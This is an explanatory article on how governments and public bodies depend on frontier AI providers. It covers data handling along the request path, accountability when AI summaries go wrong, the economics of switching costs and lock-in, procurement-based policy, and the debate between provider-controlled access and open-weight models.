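# Public Dependence on Frontier AI Companies: Accountability, Lock-in and Open-Weight Alternatives

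## Frontier models, rented access and public accountability

Public dependence on frontier AI companies is the reliance of governments, hospitals, universities and other public bodies on AI models that a few firms own and run. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the same model can summarise a medical file, translate a letter and write software. As of December 2026, the leading models come from the American companies Anthropic (Claude), OpenAI (ChatGPT and the GPT models behind it) and Google (Gemini). None of these companies gives customers a copy of its best models, so a public body using one sends text to computers the company controls and receives text back.

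Governments also rent other computing services, such as email and payroll. A rented AI model differs because its owner can change how it behaves from one day to the next, and because its output can shape decisions about people who have no contract with the owner and may never have heard of it. A public body that relies on the model may struggle to do its work if the owner raises the price, changes the model or withdraws it. When the model contributes to a wrong decision, the person harmed may be unable to find out easily why it was made.

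Few companies compete at this level because entry costs so much. Foster's *Openness in AI and downstream governance* (2025) describes model building as capital-intensive, with heavy spending on research, skills, data and computing power. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026), Cen, Gailmard and colleagues extracted business relationships from more than 13,000 public documents dated November 2022 to October 2026. Among the 1,204 companies with ties concerning AI models, the best-connected tenth accounted for about 85% of all recorded ties. Chip makers and data-centre operators were furthest upstream, supplying everyone else, while US federal agencies and the US military were near the bottom as buyers. The figures count reported relationships, not revenue, and the search began from 36 large model companies, so coverage is densest around those firms. Cen and colleagues think revenue-based market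 shares would probably look even more concentrated.

A buyer at the bottom of such a chain has little leverage. It may have only one provider, meaning a company that develops a model or sells access to one, while that provider may have many thousands of customers and can lose any of them with little harm to its business.

### Weights, and the route of a request

A language model takes a piece of text and computes how likely each possible next token (a word or part of a word) is. The computation uses a very large set of numbers called weights, which the developer sets during training by repeatedly adjusting them to fit a huge body of text. To write an answer, software picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the computation until the answer is complete. Anyone who has the weights and powerful enough computers can run the model, while everyone else has to get access from someone who does.

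A closed model's provider keeps the weights private, while an open-weight model's weights can be downloaded and run by others. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) adds that a proper open-weight release also needs the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, a full account of the model's architecture, and enough code to run the model on any input. The training data for open-weight models usually stay private. A fully open model also comes with its data, code and training recipe.

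A benefits office could buy software to help with disability claims, each of which comes with about eighty pages of forms, doctors' letters and old assessments. The software sends the file to a hosted closed model and shows a half-page summary to the caseworker, who decides the claim. This example is invented, but public bodies are moving towards similar arrangements. Australia's Department of Veterans' Affairs (DVA) planned a voluntary trial in the first half of 2026 of a prototype that picks out relevant information in long claims documents. The department has also tested a government AI environment that runs on Microsoft's Azure cloud, according to iTnews' *Veterans' Affairs tests using AI to tackle 82,645 unprocessed claims*. In the United States, Anthropic and the nonprofit Code for America announced Claude-based tools to help food-benefit caseworkers review eligibility documents, according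 to Route Fifty's *Anthropic and nonprofit partner to streamline benefits administration with AI* (2026).

When the caseworker clicks "summarise", the office's software assembles a request containing the text of the file, an instruction (list the claimant's conditions, with dates) and the name of the model. The office, and any contractor that runs the software for it, can read, keep and change everything up to this point. The software then sends the request through an API, the interface that lets a customer's software use a model on someone else's computers. The request goes to an endpoint, the address at which the provider offers the named model. The name may refer to a snapshot, which is a dated and fixed version, or to a general label that the provider can switch to a newer version.

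The request travels encrypted and has to be decrypted on arrival. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, does this for OpenAI's American and European regional addresses, so the request passes through one more company. Storage and computation can also happen in different countries. OpenAI offers storage in ten regions, including the United Kingdom, but commits to processing data within the region in only three: the United States, Europe and the United Arab Emirates. A British benefits office could therefore keep its stored data in the United Kingdom while computers abroad produce the summaries.

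When a request arrives, the provider's systems check the account and can refuse the request before the model runs. The check may cover the account's data-retention settings. Under the rules in Anthropic's *API and data retention*, customers must accept 30 days' retention of their data to use the company's newest and most capable models, including Claude Fable 5.2. Some organisations had earlier negotiated agreements under which Anthropic stored nothing. If one of them calls Claude Fable 5 without changing its settings, it gets an error message instead of an answer. It can turn on retention for part of its account, seek Anthropic's express authorisation, or, if eligible, move to a newer arrangement that places the safety records in the customer's own storage. A confidentiality promise that the benefits office won for an older model therefore may not apply to the next one.

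Once a request passes the check, the provider may put its own standing instructions, known as a system prompt, in front of the customer's text. *Position is Power* (2025) points out that every organisation in the chain can do this, often without the others knowing, and that the additions can significantly alter the output. The model then runs under settings that the customer mostly cannot see, such as numerical precision. Filters may inspect both the prompt and the answer. Microsoft, for example, evaluates both in real time on its cloud and filters them against set thresholds. A disability claim that describes self-harm could plausibly trigger such a filter, and the caseworker might see a refusal or a less detailed summary with no indication of the cause.

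After returning the summary to the office, the provider may keep a copy of the exchange. By default, OpenAI keeps logs for up to 30 days to detect misuse, and these can include prompts and responses. It does not train on API data unless the customer opts in. Customers can apply to have their content left out of the logs, but OpenAI decides who qualifies and reserves the right to exclude particular models from this exemption on written notice. Anthropic keeps the results of the safety classifiers that screen for forbidden uses, even where it has agreed not to store prompts or responses.

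### Six forms of access

The benefits office could get its summaries in other ways. These range from having staff paste claims into a chat product such as ChatGPT to self-hosting, which means running a model on computers the institution controls. The table shows who holds the main powers in each case.

| Form of access | Version | Price | Permitted use | Logs | Shut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
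| Chat product | Provider | Provider | Provider | Provider | Provider |
| API | Provider; customer chooses among snapshots on offer | Provider | Provider | Provider; customer can keep its own | Provider |
| Closed model resold through a cloud company | Provider and cloud company | Cloud company | Provider and cloud company | Either, depending on the contract | Either |
| Open-weight model hosted by a third party | Host, from published weights | Host | Host, and the model's licence | Host; customer can keep its own | Host, but the customer can take the same model elsewhere |
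| Self-hosted open-weight model | Institution | Institution pays for hardware and staff | Institution, within the licence | Institution | Institution |
| Self-hosted fully open model | Institution, with the means to study and repeat the training | Institution pays for hardware and staff | Institution, usually under a permissive licence | Institution | Institution |

The arrangements in the middle rows vary the most. Microsoft hosts OpenAI's models in its own data centres and does not give OpenAI the customer's prompts. Authorised Microsoft employees may read exchanges that the monitoring system has flagged, and Microsoft can throttle or suspend an account for abuse. Claude is sold through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and which company handles the data depends on the product. Amazon handles it on its Bedrock service. Google sells one version that Google manages and another that Anthropic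 manages, so different companies may handle the claim files of two agencies that both "use Claude on Google Cloud". For third-party models in Microsoft's catalogue, Microsoft hosts the model and processes the data, while the model's own licence governs the developer's responsibility for what the model produces. An office that wants to complain about a bad summary first has to work out whether Microsoft's terms or the model's licence covers it.

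Anyone who downloads an open-weight model controls which version they run, because their copy stays the same until they change it and the developer cannot recall it. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) treats this as a danger, since a model may turn out to be harmful and users can remove its built-in safeguards. Models also vary in how open they are. Foster cites the Open Source Initiative, a standards body, which asks that anyone be free to use, study, modify and share a system for any purpose. Companies advertise many models as open that grant only some of these freedoms, a practice critics call "open washing".

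An institution that hosts its own model needs computers and people who can run them, and the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by some months. The institution also still depends on hardware suppliers, and in Cen and colleagues' data, computing hardware is more concentrated than models are. However, a chip maker cannot alter a model that the institution already runs on its own computers.

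### Who answers for a wrong summary

Mark Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum in which the actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. This definition is narrower than the word's frequent use as praise for any institution that seems open and well behaved, and it can be checked against the facts. The actor can be an official or a whole organisation. The forum can be a parliament, a court, an audit office, a professional tribunal or, more doubtfully, an interest group. Some consequence must be possible, because otherwise the actor is only supplying information, but it need not be formal. Many ombudsmen cannot punish anyone and still secure redress.

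By this definition, transparency is not enough. A ministry can publish a register of its AI tools without any particular body reading it, asking about it or acting on it. A forum needs scrutiny, meaning inspection and testing that give it the facts on which to judge.

Suppose an AI-generated summary leaves out a consultant's letter, a caseworker with a long queue trusts the summary, and the office refuses the claim. If the claimant appeals to a tribunal, the office is the actor and the tribunal is the forum, just as they would be if a clerk had missed the letter. Agencies accept this in principle. For instance, the *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Transparency Statement* of Australia's Department of Social Services leaves responsibility for all assessments and decisions with authorised staff.

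The office can produce the original file and, if its software saved them, the instruction, the summary and the name of the model. That may be enough for this claimant, because the tribunal can read the letter and correct the decision without knowing anything about the model's weights. It is harder to find out why the summary omitted the letter and how many other claimants lost something in the same way. Someone would have to run the same system on the same file, then on many others, with the letter moved, shortened or reworded. The office can try this through the API, but it cannot be sure that the system it reaches in September is the one it used in March. The provider will probably have deleted any copy in its misuse logs after 30 days. Under Bovens's test, the provider is accountable to the tribunal only if a law or contract obliges it to answer.

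Bovens describes a related difficulty, the problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute to what a large organisation does that an outsider cannot tell who did what. One common solution is to hold the organisation liable as a single actor and let it assign blame internally. That works less well when the people involved work for separate companies. The benefits office can discipline its caseworker, but it cannot make a provider disclose a system prompt. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) adds that suppliers tend to keep what they know about risks to themselves, probably for commercial reasons, and that some risks arise only when several firms' components are combined, so no supplier knows of them beforehand. It proposes dividing responsibility according to each party's contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent harm, with the user still bearing a share.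 *Redrawing the AI Map* (2026) describes a similar split between businesses, where one firm remains answerable for a service while another firm's software holds the records needed to defend it. Both arguments are conceptual. They show that a party can be responsible for something it does not control, but not how often this has caused harm.

Holding the weights would help the office with part of its problem. Michaelov and colleagues argue that a user with an open-weight model can run a known version without a provider's hidden prompts and filters, and so can reliably test what the model does. Explaining why it does so is harder and may require the training data or code. Even then, differences in hardware and software can change the results.

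Scrutiny can fail for reasons unrelated to the supplier. In *AI performance evaluation and system impact*, a reply to a freedom-of-information request, Social Security Scotland disclosed that it had used no formal targets or benchmarks to judge the success of its AI document-reading tool. The tool extracts text from application forms and is very different from a frontier model. But no company was withholding the figures the applicant wanted, because they did not exist.

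### Dependence, lock-in and loss of scrutiny

These conditions often appear together, and people often write about them as if they were one. Dependence means that the office can no longer do its job to an acceptable standard without the service. This can happen when, for example, the office lets go of the staff who used to read whole files. An office can depend on hosted models and still be free to drop any one provider if it keeps a second one tested and ready.

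Lock-in occurs when switching costs keep a customer with a provider it would otherwise leave. Switching costs are everything the customer must spend, redo or risk to move, such as new security reviews, rewritten instructions and retrained staff. An office can be locked in even if it depends little on the tool. Its caseworkers might manage well without summaries, yet the office keeps a mediocre tool because it has paid three years in advance and switching to a better one would mean starting procurement again.

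Scrutiny can fail even without dependence or lock-in. If caseworkers paste claims into a chat product during a one-month free trial and save nothing, the office can drop the product afterwards without expense or disruption, but auditors will never be able to reconstruct that month's decisions. Conversely, auditors can test whatever they like at an office that runs an open-weight model on its own machines with complete logs, but the office may be unable to work without the model and tied to the only contractor who understands the installation.

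Each remedy addresses different risks. A second provider protects the office against a price rise or an outage, but adds another set of hidden prompts and another company's logs. A contractual right of inspection helps the auditor, but does not help if the provider shuts off the service or a government cuts access, as an export order did in June 2026. A copy of the weights on the office's own computers protects against a shutoff and against silent change, though the office still has to keep the records itself. Silent change occurs when a provider alters a model without announcing it or changing the model's name.

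## Theory: how lock-in arises

Switching costs are common outside AI. *Network Effects and Switching Costs* (Klemperer, 2005) gives the examples of moving a bank account, learning a new software package and giving up an airline's frequent-flyer miles. Economists have developed extensive theory about these costs since the 1980s, but simple arithmetic can show how they keep a customer from switching.

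### When leaving pays

Suppose an agency pays $20 per user per month for an AI assistant for 10,000 staff. A rival company sells an equally good assistant for $14 per user per month, but switching would cost a one-off $1.2 million for security reviews, rewritten prompts and staff training.

The agency would save $6 a month on each seat, or $60,000 a month in total, so it would take 20 months to recover the $1.2 million cost of switching. An agency that looks only 12 months ahead, perhaps because it has an annual budget, expects to save $720,000 and therefore stays. One that looks 24 months ahead expects to save $1.44 million, so it leaves and ends up $240,000 better off.

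The same reasoning gives the largest premium that the incumbent can charge over the rival's price. Call the switching cost S, the number of seats N and the number of months the agency looks ahead T. The agency stays as long as the premium, multiplied by N and T, is no more than S. So:

largest premium = S / (N × T)

For the agency that looks 12 months ahead, the premium is $1.2 million divided by 120,000 seat-months, or $10 per seat per month, so the incumbent can charge up to $24. For the agency that looks 24 months ahead, the premium is $5 and the incumbent can charge up to $19. An incumbent charging $20 would therefore lose the second agency.

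If the agency looks only a year ahead, it makes the same calculation every year and stays each time, so after five years it has paid an extra $3.6 million to avoid spending $1.2 million on moving. If it also doubts that the rival's product is as good, it will accept an even higher premium. A rival can weaken the incumbent's position by offering to pay part of the moving costs.

### Low prices first, higher prices later

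Firms that expect to charge an agency a premium once it is locked in will compete to win its business. Farrell and Klemperer (2006), in *Coordination and Lock-In*, describe a model with two identical firms, one customer and two periods. Serving the customer costs a firm c₁ in the first period and c₂ in the second, and the customer must pay s to change firms. Neither firm can commit in advance to its second-period price. In the second period the rival would lose money by charging less than c₂, so the incumbent can charge just under c₂ + s. Both firms foresee this profit and bid the first-period price down to c₁ − s. Over the two periods the customer pays c₁ + c₂, the same as it would without a switching cost.

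In the agency's case the switching cost is $120 per seat. If serving a seat costs either firm $14 a month and each period lasts a year, the model gives a price of $4 a month in the first year and $24 in the second. The average is $14, so the early discount fully compensates the agency for the later premium.

Farrell and Klemperer expect switching costs to raise prices on balance, because early discounts seldom fully make up for higher prices later. Firms may spend the profits they expect on marketing instead of discounts. Low early prices followed by high ones also distort how much people buy. If printers are cheap and ink is expensive, for example, customers may buy too good a printer and then use it too little. In a public body, the officials who accept a low price in the first year may not be the ones who have to fund a higher price in the third.

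Other economists argue that switching costs can make a market more competitive. *Bargains Followed by Bargains* (2016) reaches this result by modelling competition without a final period, so a firm always has to weigh profits from existing customers against the value of winning new ones. In the two-period model, the incumbent has no reason to keep its price low once the last period arrives. Klemperer acknowledges that there is little convincing empirical evidence either way, although the few laboratory experiments suggest that switching costs raise profits.

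The pattern also depends on whether a seller can charge old and new customers different prices. It can when it negotiates each contract separately, as large suppliers often do with governments. A seller that posts one price for everyone has to balance attracting new customers against profiting from existing ones. Klemperer describes a "fat-cat" effect, in which a firm with many existing customers keeps its price high to profit from them, leaving room for entrants to win new customers.

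Posted API prices look more like this second case. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) found that most closed models kept their launch price for as long as they were on sale. This offers some reassurance to customers who fear a sudden increase. But if the cost of running a model falls and its price doesn't, the provider's margin grows without any announcement.

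A recent public-sector example of the negotiated kind involves security software rather than AI. In 2021, after a series of cyberattacks, Microsoft pledged $150 million in technical services to the US government and offered agencies security upgrades free for a limited time. According to the investigative newsroom ProPublica, the offer was designed to bring in billions of dollars in later revenue and shut out competitors. ProPublica found that once the free period ended, the cost of switching effectively locked in the agencies that had installed the upgrades. In *The Federal Government Is Rushing Toward AI*, Dudley (2026) sees a parallel in the discounted AI deals the government has since announced.

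### What a contract leaves open

An agency could try to avoid later price rises by fixing prices in advance. In theory this works if the seller can commit to all its future prices and qualities, because switching costs then give it no market power. An agency can easily write a three-year price into a contract, but it is much harder to specify how a model that does not yet exist should handle disability claims, or what data its provider may keep.

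Economists call the resulting difficulty the hold-up problem. One side makes an investment that is worth much less outside the relationship. When something happens that the contract does not cover, the other side uses it to demand better terms. Oliver Williamson called the change that comes before this the "fundamental transformation". Several suppliers compete on equal terms for a contract, but the winner then has an advantage over the others because it controls assets specific to the relationship, and the buyer can end up negotiating with that supplier alone.

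The agency that looks 12 months ahead would save $720,000 in that time by moving, but the move would cost $1.2 million. It would therefore put up with a further $480,000 a year in cost or inconvenience before leaving. The incumbent could use that margin to raise the price, insist on longer data retention, refuse to supply logs or retire a model on short notice. Lock-in can weaken scrutiny even if the price never changes, because the agency cannot credibly threaten to leave over an auditor's request.

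In the 1980s, Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart studied who makes the decisions that a contract does not cover. They defined ownership of an asset as the right to make those decisions, and showed that a party without this right may invest too little because it expects the other side to take part of the return. The provider of a closed AI model makes these decisions, while an agency that has downloaded an open-weight model makes most of them for its own copy, within the licence. On this theory, an agency that relies on a closed model might sensibly avoid building elaborate systems around it, and so would lose some of the benefits of AI.

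### Where the costs come from

Most of the costs of switching AI providers are similar to those of replacing a payroll system, but others arise from the way language models work.

| Source of cost | What moving involves | New or ordinary? |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts and tests | Rewriting instructions and checking the new model's answers | Largely new |
| Agent tooling | Rebuilding the links through which a model uses other software | Partly new |
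| Fine-tuned versions | Repeating the extra training on another model | New |
| Stored data | Exporting files and chat histories, rebuilding search indexes | Mostly ordinary |
| Security approvals | Taking a new supplier through review | Ordinary |
| Staff habits | Retraining, and slower work for a time | Ordinary |
| Bundling with cloud and office software | Giving up a discount or paying for a second product | Ordinary |

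A language model has no full specification, so the same prompt can produce different answers from two models, whereas a formula should give the same result in two spreadsheet programs. When the benefits office asks for a claimant's conditions with dates, one model might give a complete list while another merges two of the conditions. The office can find out only by running many files through both. A good set of test files with known correct answers makes this easier and can be reused with any provider. Tests that only compare new answers with the old model's answers are less useful, because they count differences against a new model even when its answers are better.

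Agents are AI systems that carry out a task in several steps, for example by searching a records system, drafting a letter and filing it. Agencies have long paid to link software together, but to replace the model behind an agent they must now also check how the new model behaves when it has permission to act, since it may call the wrong tool or stop at a different point from the old one.

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a customer's own examples. If the model is closed, the provider usually keeps the adjusted weights, so the agency can take its examples elsewhere but must pay for the training again. With an open-weight model, the agency can keep the adjusted weights and move them to another host. Most of its prompts will carry over too, although Demirer and colleagues note that hosts sometimes run slightly different versions of the same model, for instance at lower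 numerical precision.

Bundling works through price. An agency that gets an AI assistant with its office software may see no reason to pay for a better one, especially if the assistant is free at first. For example, the US government's central purchasing agency announced a deal that made Microsoft's Copilot free for some customers for up to 12 months (GSA, 2025).

Retirements complicate the calculation, because an agency also has to spend money when its own provider replaces a model. Farrell and Klemperer point out that IBM's customers once faced switching costs even between its own computers, until it introduced a compatible range. Suppose $500,000 of the agency's $1.2 million would go on rewriting and retesting prompts. If the incumbent retires the model, the agency has to do much of this work even if it stays. If it has to do all of it, the extra cost of leaving falls to $700,000 and the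 payback time to just under 12 months. The agency that looked only a year ahead, which had always stayed before, would now leave. A forced upgrade is therefore a good time to invite other bids.

### The case that customers can leave easily

There are strong reasons to think that these costs will not keep customers with one provider for long. Providers offer similar APIs, and routing software can hide the remaining differences. OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, gives developers a standard interface to hundreds of them, so a developer can change models without building a new connection and can name a fallback in case the first choice fails. It charges a small fee, 5.5% on purchases of credit. Demirer and colleagues counted more than 650 models on the service by December 2025, along with 90 companies that run models for customers. Some of the open-weight models were available from more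 than 20 companies each.

Customers on OpenRouter switch models quickly. The ten most-used models in December 2025 accounted for about 60% of use by the end of the year, and none of them had been on sale in February. Anthropic, Google and xAI each had the largest share at some point in 2025. *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025), an earlier analysis of the same marketplace, found that use of a new model jumped and then settled within a few weeks, and that popular coding and chat applications used several companies' models at once. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis, 2026), in its version for the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, again reports frequent turnover among the leaders, with no model dominant across all uses.

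Falling prices add to the pressure. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026), written for the research group Epoch AI, Roodman and Bye estimate that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen 13-fold a year. Scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question with an OpenAI model released in January 2025, and 0.04 cents with another OpenAI model less than 18 months later. The cost falls about 75-fold a year just after a level of performance first becomes available, and 4.7-fold a year two years later. Estimates depend heavily on the test. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites Erol and colleagues, who found that the cost fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics benchmark but only 3.23-fold on another.

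Such a fall could outweigh the agency's switching cost. If the rival passed on a full 13-fold reduction, its price would drop from $14 to about $1.08 per seat. The agency would then recover its switching cost in a little over six months if the incumbent still charged $20. Real seat prices would fall more slowly because they also cover storage, support and other software.

The incumbent can respond, though, by cutting its own price. The largest premium it can charge depends on the switching cost, the number of seats and the agency's horizon, not on the rival's price. An incumbent that cut its price to $11 would still keep the agency that looks 12 months ahead, while charging about ten times as much as the rival. Falling prices would save the agency a great deal of money without making it any freer to leave. Customers may also spend the savings on better models. Demirer and colleagues found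 that the average price paid per token stayed roughly constant in 2025, even though the price of any given level of performance fell sharply.

Competition can create new switching costs. Epoch AI argues that small leads in model quality are hard to turn into a lasting advantage, so companies have to keep improving their models or offer other benefits, such as better integrations. Integrations make a product more useful, but customers who leave must rebuild them.

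### How often customers switch

Customers on Microsoft's Azure cloud appear to move between models less than OpenRouter users do. Demirer and colleagues found that the share of Azure customers using more than one model in a month rose from about 25% in mid-2023 to about 50% in mid-2025, but most of these customers put over 90% of their use through one model. The researchers think these firms were mainly experimenting. Most of the models in use on Azure at the time came from OpenAI, so a firm using two models often still relied on one developer.

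When customers change models, they often stay with the same company. After Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on OpenRouter fell by nearly as much as use of the new model rose, while use of competing models hardly changed. Lower prices alone also do not lead many customers to switch. Demirer and colleagues found that open-weight models were about 90% cheaper than closed models with similar benchmark scores. Yet open-weight models' share of OpenRouter use rose only from about 25% in January 2025 to 45% in August, then fell back to 25% by December.

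Customers may stay with a model because they like it, so continued use does not prove lock-in. Fradkin noticed that Claude 3.7 Sonnet attracted more use than Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro despite scoring lower on a coding benchmark and costing $3 per million input tokens, compared with $1.25 for Gemini. Limits on Gemini's early free version explain part of the gap. The rest could come from qualities the benchmark missed, brand loyalty or closer integration with coding tools. Of these, only integration is clearly a switching cost, and usage figures cannot separate its effect from the others.

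The customers in these datasets also differ from most public bodies. OpenRouter attracts developers and young companies, and programming makes up nearly half of its recent use. It is designed to make switching easy, so its turnover is probably close to the highest one could expect anywhere. Azure's customers are probably larger and more established, but the published figures do not separate out government agencies. Neither dataset shows how many customers switched providers entirely, or what switching cost them.

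### The missing number

The closest evidence on governments comes from the 1970s. Farrell and Klemperer describe a 1993 study by Shane Greenstein of how US federal agencies bought mainframe computers in that decade. Agencies tended to buy again from the same vendor, even after Greenstein accounted for other reasons that vendor might have suited them. He concluded that switching costs were an important part of the incumbent's advantage. The finding shows that competitive procurement rules do not by themselves remove lock-in, although hosted models do not tie customers to physical machines as mainframes did.

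Theory does not determine how large the switching cost is for AI. With the same seats and prices, almost any agency would switch if the cost were $300,000, which it would recover in five months, but almost none would at $6 million, which would take more than eight years to recover. The US military's difficulty in replacing Claude suggests that the cost for some systems is nearer the higher figure, but an office that uses a chatbot to polish letters may be able to switch in a week. An agency could estimate its own cost by moving one service to a second provider as a trial and recording the staff hours, fees and errors.

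## Arguments about who should control access

When customers cannot easily leave an AI provider, the provider gains power over how they work, and people disagree about who should hold that power. Some want legislatures to take it back from the officials who negotiate contracts. Others would leave it with the providers, because a company that controls a model can stop people from misusing it. A third group would give customers the model weights, and a fourth wants public institutions to fund and run models.

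### Policy made in contracts

In *Can Government of and by API Still Be Government 'for the People'?*, Goodwin and Salem (2026) argue that dependence on private AI moves policymaking out of Congress and the civil service and into procurement contracts. Agencies buy AI to supply "intelligence" in general, so they can keep giving it more work without telling the public, whereas a tank has a defined job and a person still decides when to use it. Goodwin and Salem expect agencies to keep expanding AI's role because, they say, research consistently finds that people trust AI recommendations over human judgement even when they know the AI may be wrong.

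As the system takes on more of the work, how officials configure it starts to determine policy in practice. For example, regulations might require the benefits office to consider all of a claimant's medical evidence. If officials tell the software to summarise only the "main conditions", it may leave out lesser ones, and fewer people may receive money for them, even though nobody has amended the regulations.

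To change a regulation, a US agency normally has to publish a proposal and take public comments, and relies on career civil servants to do the work. Procurement lacks many of these steps, and political appointees can dominate it more easily. In Goodwin and Salem's view, career staff can also resist unlawful orders and warn Congress about problems, which they cannot do if software has replaced them.

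Tillipman (2026), in *Military AI Policy by Contract*, calls the result "regulation by contract". Unlike a statute, an agreement with one vendor binds only those who signed it, and the public may never see its full text. The terms may also not have been written for government, since US agencies most often buy AI as ordinary commercial software, on commercial terms, according to Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* (2026). The Defense Department is the government's biggest technology buyer, so its requirements can become de facto rules elsewhere, according to Axios' *AI policy's new power center* (2026). After the department told its officials to demand "any lawful use" of the AI they buy, the government's central purchasing agency drafted a similar clause for civilian contracts.

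### Many hands and trade secrets

In 1996 Helen Nissenbaum described four barriers to accountability in societies that rely on computers. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which Nissenbaum co-wrote, applied them to machine learning. All four could arise if a caseworker relied on an AI summary that left out a consultant's letter. The caseworker, the software contractor and the model's provider would each have contributed to the error, which is the problem of many hands. The contractor could call the omission a bug of the kind all software has. The caseworker could blame the computer, and the provider could point to terms of service that disclaim liability.

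Cooper and colleagues suggest that the party who must answer for a harm need not have directly caused it. That party could be whoever can explain the system or pay for the damage, and the candidates include the officials who procure such systems. This would give an injured claimant someone to question, but the official could still lack the facts needed to reply.

A school district in Houston, Texas, rated teachers partly with EVAAS, a statistical system from the software company SAS that compared the growth in their students' test scores with the state average. In 2012 the district made low scores a ground for not renewing a teacher's contract and aimed to keep no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective. SAS treated its methods as trade secrets and would not show them to the teachers or the district. The district did not check the scores. When it found a mistake in one, it would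 not promptly correct it, because a new analysis would cost money and might change every other teacher's score.

In *Houston Federation of Teachers vs. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a federal court allowed the teachers' union to proceed with its claim that the district had denied teachers a fair procedure. An expert for the teachers had failed to reproduce the scores, despite having far more access to the underlying code than any teacher would. The judge relied on an earlier case in which two air traffic controllers had lost their jobs over drug tests and could not get a retest because the samples were gone. The district objected that the Constitution did not entitle teachers to put SAS out of business by exposing its secrets. The judge replied that the remedy was to "overturn the policy, while leaving the trade secrets intact".

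The teachers lost their other claims. The judge accepted that the scores might be a poor measure of teaching but held that the Constitution lets governments use blunt tools. In the later settlement, according to the teachers' union AFT, the district agreed not to dismiss teachers over scores they could not independently test or challenge. Education Week (2017) counted the lawsuit among more than a dozen that teachers' unions had filed across the country around the same time.

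The case shows that a court can protect people from a secret algorithm without ordering its disclosure, but it is uncertain how widely the ruling applies. In 2016 Wisconsin's highest court let judges consider a proprietary risk score in sentencing as long as it did not determine the sentence. Houston's district also argued that its scores were only one factor, but the argument failed because the district's own policies gave them so much weight. Claimants are better placed with an AI summary than with either kind of score, because a tribunal can compare the summary with the original file. Secrecy is most harmful when the output is the only evidence and nobody can recalculate it.

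### In defence of procurement

An elected government needs to be able to choose and drop its suppliers. Another Lawfare article asks whether a future president should be free to abandon the technology of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, if it refused to support asylum processing or civil rights enforcement. A law that fixed the terms of every AI contract could limit that freedom. The US government is also an unusually powerful customer. Tillipman notes that it can end an ordinary federal contract for its own convenience or order changes to the work, while a contractor that disagrees typically has to keep working and seek compensation afterwards. The Lieber Institute's *Governing Responsible Military AI Through Defense Procurement* (2026) treats purchasing as a useful way to govern military AI in its own right.

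Goodwin and Salem accept that Congress cannot foresee every use of AI, but they want it to set limits within which officials negotiate. They cite as a precedent Section 889 of a 2019 defence law, which restricted government purchases from certain Chinese companies. Procurement agencies then wrote rules to carry it out. Congress could similarly bar contractors from supplying AI for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. In the longer term, Goodwin and Salem want civil servants to design and develop the AI tools that government needs.

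This answers the objection about flexibility fairly well, because an agency could still change suppliers within the limits. The power to end a contract is also less useful when the government cannot replace the service. Goodwin and Salem point out that agencies already use Claude through products from Palantir, Microsoft and Amazon, so ending a contract with Anthropic would not by itself remove Claude. They do not measure how long a full replacement would take.

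### Control by the provider

In *Structured Access*, Shevlane (2022) sees advantages in keeping a model on its developer's computers. The developer can vet users, monitor what they do, shut out those who break the rules and withdraw a capability that turns out to be dangerous. OpenAI, for example, treated some uses of GPT-3, an early large language model, as generally safe, such as extracting keywords. It banned others, such as spam, and judged more sensitive uses case by case.

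A developer that releases the weights gives up most of this control. Users can retrain the model to remove its safeguards and pass copies to anyone, and the developer cannot take the copies back. Shevlane argues that holding back part of the software does not help much, because users will have either too little to run the model or enough to do what they like with it. For example, Microsoft researchers worried that their chatbot DialoGPT would give offensive replies, so they published it without the last piece of code it needed to produce text, but anyone who found a substitute online could run the whole chatbot.

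In Bovens's terms, controlled access makes the user an actor and the provider a forum, which can ask what the user is doing, judge it and impose a consequence. OpenAI made a similar case for its 2026 agreement with the Pentagon. Tillipman reports that the company said it runs its models only in the cloud and keeps control through a "safety stack", which lets it monitor use and check for itself that nobody crosses its limits. She thinks this may be the most meaningful protection in the deal, because it could block a forbidden use as it happens, while a contract dispute might take months or years.

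But the provider may not have to answer to anyone. It writes the rules, decides who has broken them and profits from the customers it approves. Shevlane acknowledges that developers with a commercial interest may make bad decisions about access and may not be held to account. Daniel Castro, in Tech Policy Press' *Why Congress Should Step Into the Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute*, welcomes technical safeguards as a backstop but says that a company's ethical commitments cannot replace public policy. Competition may also weaken those commitments. According to Tillipman, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff he hoped the government would accept the safety stack to get the best models, even if it "annoys them". He expected at least one rival to offer to do whatever the government wanted.

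Shevlane replies that governments or independent bodies could set the rules for access. They could also require developers to let outside researchers examine their models, or create a central organisation to host models from many developers and decide who may use each one. Shevlane doubts that releasing weights spreads power as widely as its supporters think, because someone who downloads a model can use it but has no say over how others do. Handcuffs are widely available, but they mainly help the police, who have the legal right to make arrests. Similarly, an employee cannot use workplace surveillance software to monitor the boss.

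The analogy gives good reason to doubt that access alone makes people equal, but a benefits office that wants to keep a model running has a more modest aim than equality. The other part of the reply depends on institutions that do not yet exist. Without them, controlled access makes users accountable to the provider but does nothing to ensure that the public can hold the provider accountable.

### Can a developer make release safer?

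A developer could instead try to leave dangerous skills out of a model before releasing it. In 2019 OpenAI initially released only smaller versions of its GPT-2 model, hoping they would be less useful for producing fake news. Shevlane calls this imprecise, because the smaller models were worse at almost everything.

Researchers have also looked for ways to protect a model that runs on the user's own computers, and Shevlane describes three. A developer can release a smaller model that is trained to imitate the original but is harder to adapt to new tasks. The developer can also add weights that have no effect until someone modifies them, which then changes the model's performance dramatically. Or the developer can train the model to work well only for users who have a secret key.

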